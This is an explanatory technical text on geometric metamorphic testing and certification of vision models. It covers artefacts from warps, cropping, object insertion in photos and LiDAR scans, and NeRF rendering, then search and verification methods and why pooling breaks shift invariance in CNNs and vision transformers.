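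Shrinking a picture can cause aliasing, in which detail too fine for the new grid appears as a false, coarser pattern. Suppose a fence has alternating dark and bright columns, 0, 100, 0, 100, and the program halves the width by keeping every second column. The fence becomes completely dark, or completely bright if the picture starts one column later. Averaging each pair of columns gives 50 in both cases. OpenCV suggests a method based on pixel areas for shrinking, but its resizing function uses bilinear interpolation by default. This reads at most four old pixels for each new one, so if a picture shrinks to a quarter of its width and height, at least 12 of every 16 pixels have no effect.

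Many networks also reduce the resolution of their internal data, and any aliasing this causes is a weakness of the model, unlike aliasing in the follow-up input, which is a fault of the test.

### Filling, cropping or wrapping the edges

A shift or rotation leaves part of the frame empty. For example, rotating a square picture by 30° about its centre leaves about 15% of the frame empty. The tester can fill the gap with black, a mirror image of the picture or a blend of nearby pixels. Filling the gap doesn't move the remaining source pixels, but the border may look unlike anything in the training data.

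In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested classifiers on shifted and rotated images, with the gaps filled in black. To check whether the wrong labels were due to content moving out of the frame, they repeated the tests on a "black canvas", a black margin wide enough to keep the whole picture in view, and accuracy still fell. Accuracy also dropped significantly when they trained a network with one kind of filling, black or mirrored, and tested it with the other. An unfamiliar border can therefore account for part of a measured failure.

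Cropping avoids artificial pixels but removes content, which may include part of the object. After a 30° rotation, the largest upright square without gaps has 73% of the original width, and the tester should crop the source picture to the same size before comparing outputs.

Results can differ greatly between tests that fill and tests that crop. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, shifted images by one pixel in several ways. One was to move a crop within the photograph. Another was to shrink the photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, place it on a black background of 224 by 224 pixels and move it there. The networks VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 changed their label for 6–7% of pictures with the moved crop and 18–20% with the black background. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the border,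 because shrinking the photograph also made the objects smaller.

A cyclic shift wraps the pixels around, so those that leave on one side return on the other. No content disappears, and the opposite shift restores the picture exactly. This makes cyclic shifts convenient for mathematical proofs about networks, but the wrapping usually creates a seam with unrelated content on either side. Michaeli and colleagues name some cases where the result is realistic, including an object on a uniform background, where the shift looks the same as real movement, and a 360° camera, where a horizontal shift matches turning the camera.

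When an ordinary camera turns slightly, it loses a strip of the scene on one side and gains a new strip on the other. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, call this kind of image shift realistic. To produce it, they cut a square of 224 by 224 pixels out of a picture of 256 by 256. Moving the square one pixel to the right removes the leftmost column, adds a new column on the right and moves the others one place left. A centred square has 16 spare pixels on each side. They use only pictures in which the object stays fully visible in every crop, so the correct label cannot change.

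A model that passes a test with cyclic shifts may still fail one with realistic shifts. Shifman and Weiss found that even a network designed to be unaffected by cyclic shifts can change its output when a new column enters the frame.

Testers also have to check how the program processes the crop before passing it to the model. If the program takes a crop 1,000 pixels wide and then resizes it to 224, moving the crop by one pixel shifts the model's input by only about 0.22 pixels.

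### Moving one object in a photograph

To test whether a detector follows a single object, the tester can move it and leave the rest of the scene alone. The object's box must then move while the other boxes stay the same. The usual procedure is:

1. A segmentation model marks the object's pixels, and a program cuts them out.
2. An inpainting program fills the hole with plausible background.
3. The program pastes the object in its new place, behind anything nearer to the camera, and adjusts its size and colours.

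Each step can leave traces. If the cut-out omits the object's shadow, the shadow stays behind. If the cut-out is too large, a rim of the old background moves with the object. The photograph doesn't show what was behind the object, so the filling is a guess, and it may contain shapes that a detector reports as a new object.

The new position also limits the size. Suppose a level camera with a focal length of f pixels hangs h metres above a flat road. An object H metres tall at distance Z touches the road fh/Z pixels below the horizon and is fH/Z pixels tall in the picture. Dividing one by the other gives

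height in pixels = (H/h) × distance of its base below the horizon.

If the camera and the car's roof are both 1.5 metres above the road, the car's height in the picture equals the distance of its wheels below the horizon. If a tester copies the image of such a car 10 metres away and pastes it at 20 metres without shrinking it, the car looks 3 metres tall. Shrinking the image corrects the height, but the tester still cannot turn a flat cut-out to follow a bend in the road.

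Gao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-sensor Fusion Perception Systems*, argue that MetaOD, an earlier tool that pastes objects into images, has difficulty finding valid positions because it lacks three-dimensional information. It may, for example, leave a car hanging in the air. Their tool, MultiTest, inserts new cars into scenes from KITTI, which contain both a camera image and a laser scan. It identifies the road points in the scan, builds a surface from them and chooses a position and heading on that surface. It rejects the position if the new car's bounding box would contain points from another object. A virtual camera with the same settings as the real one then renders a three-dimensional car model. MultiTest adjusts the car's colours to the scene and lets it cover only objects that are farther away.

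The detector must find the inserted car and still find the objects it found before. MultiTest excludes objects that the inserted car hides by more than 90%, since missing them would not be an error.

To measure realism, Gao and colleagues used FID, a score that compares a network's internal features for real and generated pictures. Lower scores mean greater similarity. In positions chosen by MultiTest, rendered cars scored 86.89 and cars copied from other KITTI pictures scored 107.62. Copied cars in random positions scored 106.13, so FID hardly depends on whether a car stands on the road and has to be combined with a check of the placement. Gao and colleagues also asked 16 people to rank the scenes, and more of them preferred MultiTest's scenes than those of any simpler method.

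### Moving an object in a laser scan

A LiDAR sensor sends out laser beams in known directions and measures the distance to the first surface each one hits. The resulting points form a point cloud. Rotating the points of a car takes one matrix multiplication, but the result differs from what the sensor would have recorded if the car had turned.

A scan contains points only on the sides of a car that face the sensor. Suppose the sensor is directly behind a car and a program turns the car's points by 30°. One long side of the car should now face the sensor, but it has no points because the beams never reached it in the original scan.

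Moving the car farther away also reduces the number of beams that hit it. If neighbouring beams are 0.2° apart horizontally and 0.4° apart vertically, their points lie about 3.5 by 7 centimetres apart on a surface 10 metres away, so the rear of a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high has about 1,100 points. At 20 metres both gaps double, and the same surface has only about 280. If the tester moves the original points without removing any, the distant car has about four times as many as it should.

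The car also blocks beams that would otherwise have reached the road and objects behind it. Moving only the car's points leaves a gap at the old position with nothing to cause it, and leaves points at the new position that the car should hide.

Ray casting solves these problems by simulating the sensor's beams. The program sends a line from the sensor in each beam direction and records the first point where it hits a three-dimensional model. MultiTest uses this method to insert cars, then removes a few points at random and adds small distance errors to imitate a real sensor. Gao and colleagues scored the scans with FRD, the counterpart of FID for point clouds. With positions chosen by MultiTest, ray casting scored 88.87, compared with 115.62 for copying points from other scans.

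Guo, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Generate Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems*, extend the method to existing objects and to vehicles that share their scans. Their tool, V2XGen, moves, rotates or rescales a car as follows:

1. It deletes all points inside the car's three-dimensional box.
2. It rebuilds the road surface and uses ray casting to add the missing ground points. Where the car had hidden another object, it inserts a model of the same size and computes that object's missing points too.
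3. It inserts a car in the new pose by ray casting.
4. It removes the points behind the new car, and the parts of the new car that nearer objects hide.

V2XGen repeats these steps for every vehicle's scan, using a shared coordinate system, so that all scans show the same car from different sides. It limits rotations to between 5° and 30° in either direction and changes each dimension by at most 10%. New positions must be on the road, and the tool recalculates the car's vertical position so that it does not float or sink.

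V2XGen lowered FRD by an average of 5.2% after one edit and 12.5% after three, compared with simpler edits that moved or deleted points directly. FRD measures overall similarity to real scans, so a lower FRD does not show that an individual edit is correct.

### Producing a new camera view

A viewpoint change can reveal surfaces that the source picture doesn't show. A simulator can render any view of a modelled scene and supply the exact depths that the relations for a moving camera require. However, Weihl, Wehbe and Wąsowski (2024), in *NeRF-To-Real Tester*, note that simulated pictures often look artificial and that their usefulness depends on the knowledge of the engineers who design the simulator.

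Photographing the scene again produces real pictures, but it takes time, and underwater robots need an offshore mission for each session. People, clouds and shadows may also move between the two photographs. Two cameras that fire at the same moment avoid this, but they provide only the viewpoints where they are mounted. The tester also has to measure the camera positions and find the depths separately.

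Novel view synthesis builds a model of a real scene from photographs and renders it from new viewpoints. One method uses a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour c and a density σ. The density is close to zero in empty air and high at a surface.

To render a picture from a requested camera pose, the program sends a ray through each pixel and adds up the colours along it:

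C = ∫ P(t) σ(t) c(t) dt, where P(t) = exp(−∫ σ(s) ds).

C is the pixel's colour and t is the distance along the ray. The second integral runs from the start of the ray to t, so P(t) is the probability that nothing has blocked the ray before that point. In practice the program adds up a limited number of samples. Suppose a ray passes through air, then the edge of a leaf that blocks 80% of it, and then hits a wall. If the leaf's brightness is 200 and the wall's is 50, the pixel's brightness is 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 50 = 170.

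Training starts from photographs with known camera poses, which another program usually estimates from the same photographs. Training adjusts the network until its rendered pixels match the real ones, so it can only correct errors that are visible in the photographs. If only one photograph shows a surface, the network can place that surface at the wrong depth and still reproduce the photograph perfectly.

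The error appears when the camera moves sideways, because the wrong depth makes the surface shift by the wrong amount. It grows as the camera moves farther. More photographs from different positions reduce the error, but surfaces that no photograph shows must still be guessed. Weihl and colleagues found blurred patches and "ghost walls" in their renders where the photographs gave too little information.

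Gaussian splatting, introduced in 2023, represents the scene as many coloured, partly transparent blobs instead of a network. The program projects the blobs onto the picture, sorts them by distance and blends them from front to back, much as a NeRF combines its samples, but usually much faster. The blobs are also fitted to photographs, so the method has the same weakness as a NeRF away from the training views, where gaps or stretched blobs may appear.

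Weihl and colleagues, who built the tool N2R-Tester, used at least 300 photographs for each of ten scenes and trained each NeRF for about 1.5 hours on two graphics cards. Rendering then produced 2.4 pictures per second at 960 by 540 pixels. Each NeRF had its own scale, so they had to choose the camera movements for every scene by hand. When they moved the camera up, for example, they also tilted it down to keep the main object in view. A tester who wants to predict positions in metres would first have to measure a known length in the scene.

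### Separating artefacts from model failures

The basic control is an identity transformation, in which the tester runs the source input through the same processing without the geometric change. Any difference between the model's outputs on the original and processed inputs is due to the processing.

For image warps, a rotation by 0° is not a sufficient control, because each output pixel maps exactly onto an input pixel and the program copies the picture without blurring it. Rotating by 10° and then back by 10° does include the blur from interpolation, but it interpolates twice, so it tends to overstate the blur of a single rotation.

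For a NeRF, the corresponding control is to render a view that has also been photographed. Weihl and colleagues compared such renders with the photographs and found a statistically significant dependence between picture quality and the tested programs' outputs in 38 of 48 combinations of measures. They therefore used renders for both the source and transformed inputs in their viewpoint tests. This removes differences common to all renders, but not those that grow as the camera moves away from the training views. To measure these, the tester can leave some photographs out of the training and render their viewpoints, which should be about as far from the training views as the test views are.

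| Method | Control | Artefact that it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Image warp | Apply the transformation and its reverse | Blur from interpolation |
| Filled border | Cover the same area of the source picture with the same filling | Reaction to an unfamiliar border |
| Object moved in a photograph | Paste the object back in its old place; separately, fill the hole and leave it empty | Bad outlines and colours; false objects in the filling |
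| Object moved in a laser scan | Delete the object and reinsert it in its old pose | Changed shape or point pattern |
| Simulator | Compare with real photographs from matching viewpoints | Artificial appearance |
| Repeated photography | Take two photographs from the same position | Changes in light, moving objects and sensor noise |
| NeRF or Gaussian splatting | Render the viewpoints of photographs left out of training | Blur, gaps and false surfaces |

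The tester can then use the control to sort the violations. Suppose a classifier changes its label for 120 of 1,000 pictures after a rotation and for 50 of the same 1,000 after the control. If 40 pictures appear in both groups, processing alone could explain those 40 violations. The other 80 are better evidence that the classifier reacted to the rotation.

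## How are the transformations to test chosen, and can all of them be covered?

A geometric relation usually covers a range of transformations, such as every rotation of up to 30° in either direction, but each test checks only one of them. A classifier may give the same label at 0°, 10° and 12° but a different one at 11°, so finding the violation depends on which angles the tester tries.

A rotation has one parameter, the angle. Following it with a shift adds two more, the horizontal and vertical offsets. The table orders the methods for choosing parameter values by how much of the parameter space they cover.

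| Method | Settings that it checks | What a result without violations shows for one picture |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | Evenly spaced values | No violation at the grid points |
| Random sampling, including worst of k | k random draws | Violating settings are probably rare |
| Guided search | Settings that earlier results favour | The search found nothing, with no limit on what it missed |
| Exhaustive enumeration | One setting for every distinct image | No violation anywhere in the range |
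| Mathematical proof | The whole continuous range | No violation anywhere in the range, for some methods only with a stated probability |

### Grids and random samples

Engstrom and colleagues compared several ways of choosing rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about 10% of the picture's size. One was a grid of 31 angles, five horizontal offsets and five vertical offsets, which gives 775 transformations per picture. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the angles were 2° apart and the offsets 12 pixels apart. The grid therefore included 25 of the 49 × 49 = 2,401 whole-pixel shifts in that range. Azulay and Weiss found that a shift of one pixel can change a model's predicted label, so violations can easily fall between the grid points.

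With random sampling, the tester can estimate how much a test has missed. If a share q of the transformations in the range causes a violation for a picture, k random draws find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − q)^k.

If q is the chance that a single draw produces a violation, ten draws will include at least one violation 89% of the time when q is 20%, but only 10% of the time when q is 1%. After 300 draws without a violation, the tester can be 95% confident that q is below 1%. Engstrom and colleagues found that for most pictures only a few grid points caused an error, but for a significant fraction of pictures at least 20% of the grid points did.

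The tester can report the average result of the k draws or only the worst. The choice makes a large difference, as the accuracies of three ordinarily trained networks from the 2017 study show. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes.

| Transformation of each picture | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
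| One random draw | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random draws | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Worst of the 775 grid points | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

The ImageNet network thus scores 63% or 31% on the same range of transformations, depending on how the tester picks them. Failure rates from two studies are comparable only if both studies used the same range and picked transformations from it in the same way.

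### Why gradient search works poorly here

Gradient search is the standard way to find harmful pixel noise (small brightness changes that mislead a network). It computes how a tiny change in each input value affects the network's loss, a measure of how badly the output fits the correct label. It then changes the input slightly in the direction that raises the loss most, and repeats. A colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, too many for a grid search to cover their combinations. Gradient search still works because, in earlier experiments with pixel noise, searches from different starting points reached similarly high losses.

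Rotation and shift have only three parameters, but the loss rises and falls many times as they change. Suppose the loss has a low peak at 4° and a high one at 11°, and the predicted label changes only near 11°. A gradient search that starts at 2° climbs to 4° and stops there. On MNIST, Engstrom and colleagues also found large flat regions, where the gradient gives no useful direction. They allowed 200 steps per search, yet on CIFAR-10 the search lowered accuracy less than a single random transformation did. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirmed that searching a 775-point grid works better than gradient search.

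A grid search over three parameters is practical for any model and requires only the model's outputs, while gradient search also requires its internal values. However, the uneven loss was observed in networks of that period, and newer ones may differ.

### Learning which relation to try

A tester with many relations and little time has to choose among the relations as well as their settings. *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits* automates the choice with a contextual bandit. This is a learning program that repeatedly picks one of several options, receives a reward for that option only, and gradually favours options that paid off in similar situations. The tool, Tetraband, handles each source picture as follows:

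1. A separate network summarises the picture in 512 numbers.
2. The main bandit uses this summary to pick one of seven transformations: rotation, shear, two flips, blurring, conversion to grey or inversion of the colours.
3. For rotation and shear, a second bandit picks the angle in steps of 5°.
4. The tested model processes the transformed picture. The main bandit receives a reward of 1 for a violation and 0 for a pass.
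5. The second bandit receives 10,000 for a violation at 5° and half as much for each further step, so it favours the smallest angles that cause a failure.

Tetraband also makes some random choices so that it keeps trying neglected options. For SqueezeNet, a small classifier, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 96.6% to 72.9% with randomly chosen transformations and to 54.0% with Tetraband's choices. For a detector on COCO pictures, average precision fell from 54.3% to 36.3% with random choices and to 23.1% with Tetraband's. Tetraband took 0.10 seconds per picture for the classifier, compared with 0.06 for random choice. Trying all 59 settings on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures would require 590,000 transformed inputs instead of 10,000.

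The bandit's reward counts violations, whether or not it is reasonable to expect the relation to hold. Turning pictures upside down changed SqueezeNet's predictions most often, in about 51% of cases, and the model misclassified 75% of upside-down cars. A user who never expects upside-down cars learns little from these failures, but the bandit receives the same reward for them as for any other violation. The tester therefore has to remove doubtful relations before the bandit starts learning.

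### Combining transformations

A model may tolerate a rotation and a shift separately but fail when they occur together. In the grid tests by Engstrom and colleagues, ImageNet accuracy was 60% under the worst shift, 45% under the worst rotation and 31% under the worst combination. Six transformations with ten settings each give a million combinations, so testers need a way to select a few good ones.

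HOMRS, the tool of Tambon and colleagues, searches for a small set of combinations that works on a whole collection of pictures. In their 2021 experiments, each set held five chains of up to three transformations. The available transformations were rotation by up to 10°, shifts of up to two pixels, scaling by up to 10%, shear, blur and contrast. A genetic algorithm kept a population of 50 sets, exchanged chains between them and randomly altered settings. It favoured sets that

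- caused at least one violation for as many pictures as possible,
- activated many of the network's neurons, a goal that DeepTest had also used when choosing transformations for driving networks, and
- contained chains with different effects inside the network.

The selected sets caused a violation for 76% of handwritten digits with LeNet, compared with 21% for random sets. With VGG, a larger network, the selected sets caused a violation for 43% of photographs of house numbers, compared with 18% for random sets. On pictures that the search had not used, the selected sets still caused violations for 78% with LeNet and 41% with VGG, so a tester can apply them to new pictures without searching again.

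Tambon and colleagues also checked whether the transformed pictures remained meaningful to the network. They ran it repeatedly with randomly chosen neurons switched off and measured how much its answers varied. They rejected any chain that made the network too uncertain across the collection. Three of the 30 random sets for digits failed this check, and they had the highest violation rates of all the random sets, so a high rate can just mean that the transformations ruined the pictures. However, because the check relies on the tested network's uncertainty, it may reject a legitimate transformation that the network handles badly.

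### MetaVLM: searching for small changes with large effects

HOMRS looks for transformations that work on many pictures. Yousaf, Arrieta and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software*, instead search separately for each picture. Their tool, MetaVLM, tests vision-language models (VLMs), which process images together with text. The intended use is an underwater robot that collects litter, so the models have to report animals, vegetation, man-made objects and trash. All six relations are invariance relations:

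| Transformation | Range | Geometric? |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | −5° to 5° | Yes |
| Scaling | Factor 0.7 to 1.3 | Yes |
| Horizontal shear | −0.15 to 0.15 | Yes |
| Horizontal shift | −3% to 3% | Yes |
| Histogram equalisation, which raises contrast | Clip limit 1 to 2 | No |
| Downsampling, which removes detail | Factor 0.9 to 1 | No |

A candidate test consists of six on-off switches and six settings, and MetaVLM applies the active transformations in a fixed order. The search has two objectives. It minimises the size of the transformation,

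sum of |setting − neutral value| / largest allowed deviation,

taken over the active transformations. A rotation by 3° with a shift of 2% scores 3/5 + 2/3 ≈ 1.27. At the same time, the search maximises the change in the model's output. BLIP, one of the two tested models, returns object counts. If the count in a category changes by d, that category contributes d/(d + 1), so two extra animals and one missing plant score 2/3 + 1/2 ≈ 1.17. The other model, CLIP, returns a confidence score for each category, and MetaVLM adds up the absolute differences.

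These objectives conflict because larger transformations tend to change the output more. NSGA-II, the genetic algorithm that HOMRS also uses, therefore searches for a set of compromises. It gives priority to a candidate if no other candidate is at least as good on both objectives and better on one, then mixes and alters these candidates to produce new ones. Yousaf and colleagues measured the quality of the final set by its hypervolume, which is larger when the set contains small transformations with large effects.

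They used 30 underwater photographs that BLIP had classified correctly and ran both MetaVLM and a random search ten times on each.

| Better method, by number of photographs | CLIP | BLIP |
|---|---|---|
| MetaVLM | 16 | 11 |
| Random search | 1 | 7 |
| No significant difference | 13 | 12 |

With 30 comparisons at the 5% level, chance alone would produce one or two significant differences, so random search's single win on CLIP may be due to chance. Its seven wins on BLIP are too many to explain this way. Yousaf and colleagues suggest that large changes in BLIP's answers are easy to find, so guiding the search helps less.

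MetaVLM found violations with fewer transformations than random search. With one transformation, BLIP's counts changed in 92.8% of cases under MetaVLM and 37.8% under random search. Because MetaVLM looks for violations, its 92.8% doesn't measure how often BLIP would fail under ordinary camera movement, and the random figure is a better guide to that.

For CLIP, the violation rate depends on the tolerance. With a single transformation, MetaVLM's violation rate was 73.3% when a change of one percentage point in confidence counted as a violation, 5.5% at three points and zero at five. A change in confidence may not change the category that CLIP ranks first, so a CLIP violation is a weaker finding than a changed count.

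Some of these transformations can also change how many objects are visible, which makes it doubtful that the counts should be equal. Enlarging a picture by a factor of 1.3 within the original frame leaves only 1/1.3², or about 59%, of the scene's area visible. If ten objects were spread evenly over the picture, about four would have their centres outside the frame, and a correct model would report fewer objects. Small shifts and rotations can also remove objects near the edges. The relation for scaling alone is therefore one of the least reliable, yet it accounted for 38.1% of the BLIP violations that MetaVLM found, more than any other transformation or combination.

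When the picture is enlarged, the tester can crop the source picture to the area that remains visible before comparing the counts, as with a rotation, or require only that the count does not rise. Shrinking the whole picture removes no objects, so it is still fair to expect equal counts as long as the objects are recognisable.

Yousaf and colleagues tested two models that were already old, CLIP (2021) and BLIP (2022). Their study therefore supports the search method but does not show how VLMs of 2026 behave.

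### Enumerating every distinct image

A guided search that finds no violation may have overlooked one. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, showed that a tester can sometimes check every possible result instead. There are infinitely many angles between −2° and 2°, but if the program rounds each rotated position to the nearest pixel, many neighbouring angles produce exactly the same picture, which leaves a finite number of pictures to check.

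When an image is rotated by θ, a pixel 100 places to the right of the centre moves to a point 100 sin θ places above or below its old row. Its rounded row changes only when this distance passes 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on, which happens at about 0.29°, 0.86°, 1.43° and then just over 2°. The tool VeriVis collects the angles at which any pixel's rounded row or column changes, and tests one angle from each interval between them.

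To see how many angles this gives, consider a square picture W pixels wide and a small range of angles α, in radians.

1. A pixel at distance x horizontally and y vertically from the centre moves about αy sideways and αx up or down. It therefore crosses about α(|x| + |y|) of the lines halfway between pixels.
2. The average of |x| + |y| over the picture is W/2, so the W² pixels make about αW³/2 crossings in total.
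3. A quarter turn maps the pixel grid onto itself, so the pixels form groups of four that cross lines at the same angles. This leaves about αW³/8 different angles.

For a total range of 4° and a width of 224 pixels, the estimate is about 98,000, and Pei and colleagues list 95,496. For a width of 299 pixels, they list 225,552. They also prove that, for a picture with n pixels, the number of distinct results grows at most in proportion to n for shifts, n² for rotation or scaling, and n³ for shear.

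A 2017 study tested six ImageNet classifiers on ten pictures per transformation. Depending on the classifier, about 5% to 27% of the distinct rotations within 2° changed the predicted label, as did about 5% to 49% of the shifts within ten pixels. Checking all rotations of one picture took about 12 minutes with VGG-19, the slowest classifier, on a laptop with a graphics card.

VeriVis can also confirm that a picture has no violation. MobileNet kept its label under all three reflections (left-right, upside down and both) for 32.8% of 100,000 ImageNet test pictures. The paper's headline figure of 31.7% of pictures verified averages this result with those for three filters, which replace each pixel with the median, minimum or maximum of its neighbourhood. The average doesn't include rotation.

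Combining transformations soon makes enumeration too slow. Pairing the 95,496 rotations with 400 shifts gives 38 million pictures, which would take VGG-19 about 2.6 days for one photograph at the speed Pei and colleagues measured. The count also depends on rounding positions to whole pixels. With bilinear interpolation, brightness changes gradually with the angle, so there are many more distinct pictures. If the program also passes unrounded brightness values to the model, the tester can't list them all in practice.

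### Proving that a whole range is safe

Certification replaces individual tests with a proof that covers every setting in a continuous range. The verifier first computes limits on each pixel's value over the range. It then works out, layer by layer, which outputs the network could produce from pixels within those limits.

The simplest limits are intervals, which record only each pixel's lowest and highest value. Suppose a row is black except for one pixel with brightness 100, and the picture shifts right by t pixels, with t between 0 and 1. With bilinear interpolation, the bright pixel's value becomes 100(1 − t) and its right neighbour's becomes 100t. A tiny network adds the two values and labels the picture "dog" if the sum exceeds 50. The sum is always 100, so the label cannot change. But the intervals show only that each value lies between 0 and 100, which allows any sum from 0 to 200,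 so the verifier cannot prove that the label stays the same. If it keeps both values as formulas in t, the t cancels in the sum and the proof succeeds.

Under rotation, pixel values follow curves instead of straight lines. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) explains that a widely used verifier, DeepPoly, needs linear limits, which a rotation does not directly supply. DeepG, a method from 2019, produces them by enclosing each pixel's value p(θ) between two lines:

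Aθ + B ≤ p(θ) ≤ A′θ + B′.

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe how DeepG finds the lower line:

1. It computes the pixel's value at a number of sample angles and fits a line that lies on or below all of them, as close as possible on average.
2. It calculates a limit on how quickly the gap between the curve and the line can change.
3. It lowers the line enough to allow for the angles between samples. If no angle is more than 0.05° from a sample and the gap changes by at most 20 brightness levels per degree, lowering the line by one level is enough.

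The upper line works the same way. The proof succeeds if the lowest possible score of the original class is higher than the highest possible score of every other class. Dividing the range into smaller parts gives tighter limits but takes more time.

A successful proof guarantees only that one picture's label stays the same throughout the range, given a particular method of interpolation and border filling. A failed proof does not establish a violation, because the bounds may have been too loose.

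Randomised smoothing offers a different guarantee. It turns the network into a new classifier that applies many random transformations to the input and returns the most frequent label. For shifts that add up exactly, if the random shifts follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and the network gives the winning label with probability p, the new classifier keeps that label for every shift smaller than

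σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 5 pixels and p = 0.9, this is about 6.4 pixels. Two successive rotations interpolate twice and so differ slightly from a single one. TSS, a method from 2021, therefore adds a limit on the interpolation error.

Smoothing needs only the network's outputs, so it can handle larger networks than methods that follow every layer. But it estimates p from samples, so its guarantee holds only with a chosen probability, and the guarantee covers the voting classifier instead of the original network. Cohen and colleagues, who work on runway detection for aircraft, rule out smoothing for this reason. Voting also doesn't always improve accuracy. When Engstrom and colleagues tried it without a proof, accuracy against the grid rose from 59% to 70% for a CIFAR-10 network trained on rotated and shifted pictures, but fell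 from 26% to 19% for an ordinary MNIST network.

Verifiers have improved most in speed. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) reported a verifier 60 to 42,600 times faster than earlier ones. They could therefore use it during training to make networks easier to certify, and they were the first to verify a driving network against geometric changes. Cohen and colleagues consider the verifier's interval bounds imprecise. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) instead encloses each pixel's curve between several line segments, which is more precise but, according to Cohen and colleagues, difficult to apply to large networks.

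In 2025, *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* extended certification to scenes where several objects each undergo their own transformations. Cohen and colleagues followed in April 2026 with Super-DeepG, which replaces DeepG's step-by-step calculations with formulas that a graphics card can evaluate in parallel. They report speeds up to 526 times higher and significant results on TinyImageNet without special training. TinyImageNet images are 64 by 64 pixels, so they have about a twelfth as many pixels as the 224 by 224 images that a typical ImageNet classifier takes.

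Viewpoint changes remain harder. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (May 2026) certified classifiers against camera movements, but had to treat the scene as flat. The table gives the share of pictures for which the proof succeeded. GTSRB is a collection of pictures of German traffic signs.

| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0° to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
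| Pitch, 0° to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw, 0° to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| x direction, 0 to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| y direction, 0 to 1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| z direction, 0 to 1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |

The two movements with the highest shares, roll and the y direction, are equivalent to a rotation and a shear under the paper's assumptions. The paper presents the zeros for traffic signs as a lack of robustness, but 178 of those proofs ran out of time, which leaves open whether the label can change. MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures are only 28 and 32 pixels wide, so even the successful proofs cover much smaller images than most deployed cameras produce.

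## Do image classifiers keep their answer after small shifts and rotations?

Image classifiers usually keep their label when a picture moves by one pixel. In tests between 2018 and 2024, ordinary networks changed their label for about 2% to 30% of pictures after such a shift, depending on the network and on how the testers produced the shift. The labels change partly because of how the networks lower a picture's resolution.

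### Why a convolution follows a shift

A convolutional network finds small patterns, such as edges, by sliding short lists of weights, called filters, over the picture. At each position, it multiplies the pixels under the filter by the weights and adds up the results. For example, the filter (−1, 1) subtracts each pixel from the one to its right, so it turns the row 0, 0, 5, 5, 0, 0 into 0, 5, 0, −5, 0. If the row shifts one pixel to the right, to 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 0, the result is 0, 0, 5, 0, −5, which is the same pattern shifted one place to the right.

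This happens because the network uses the same weights everywhere in the picture. Shifting and filtering therefore commute, meaning that they give the same result in either order, except near the edges.

Many classifiers then average each filter's responses over the whole picture and use these averages to choose a label. An average doesn't depend on where the responses are, so a network built only from these steps would keep its label after any shift that left the whole object in view. Kunihiko Fukushima used this reasoning in the 1980s when he designed the neocognitron, a forerunner of today's convolutional networks.

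### How subsampling breaks the relation

To save computation, most networks also reduce the resolution of their internal data several times. A common method is max pooling with a stride of two, which divides a row into pairs and keeps the larger value of each pair.

| Row | Pixel values | After max pooling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0, 0, 5, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 5, 0, 0 | 1.25 |
| Shifted by one pixel | 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.5 |
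| Shifted by two pixels | 0, 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 5, 0 | 1.25 |

In the source row, the two bright pixels fall into the same pair. After a one-pixel shift, they fall into different pairs, so pooling keeps both and the average doubles. A network that outputs "dog" when the average exceeds 2 would change its label. After a two-pixel shift, the bright pixels share a pair again and the average is the same as in the source row.

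Each time a network subsamples, fewer shifts are guaranteed to preserve its label. If it halves the resolution five times, the guarantee holds only when the picture moves by a multiple of 32 pixels both horizontally and vertically, which is one shift in 1,024. Azulay and Weiss put the total reduction in InceptionResNetV2, a network from 2016, at a factor of 60, which leaves one shift in 3,600. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports the same pattern in a small model for handwritten digits, whose accuracy peaked when the shift was a multiple of the pooling size and dropped in between.

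Azulay and Weiss also tested the explanation in two ways. First, they trained separate classifiers on the outputs of early and late layers. A one-pixel shift changed fewer than 5% of labels with early layers, and the share rose with depth, as more subsampling steps came before the classifier. Second, they trained a network without any subsampling on the small CIFAR-10 pictures. It was completely invariant to shifts and about as accurate as a similar network with subsampling, at roughly 80%. They thought larger pictures would require too much computation.

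### Patches and position codes in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and converts each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Attention layers then combine information from different tokens. With patches four pixels wide, the row

a b c d | e f g h

becomes, after a one-pixel shift,

z a b c | d e f g.

A small shift changes the contents of every patch. Michaeli and Soudry (2025) point out in *Alias-Free ViT* that cutting a picture into patches and converting each one to a vector is the same calculation as a convolution that moves one patch width at each step. A transformer with 16-pixel patches therefore lowers the resolution by a factor of 16 in its first layer.

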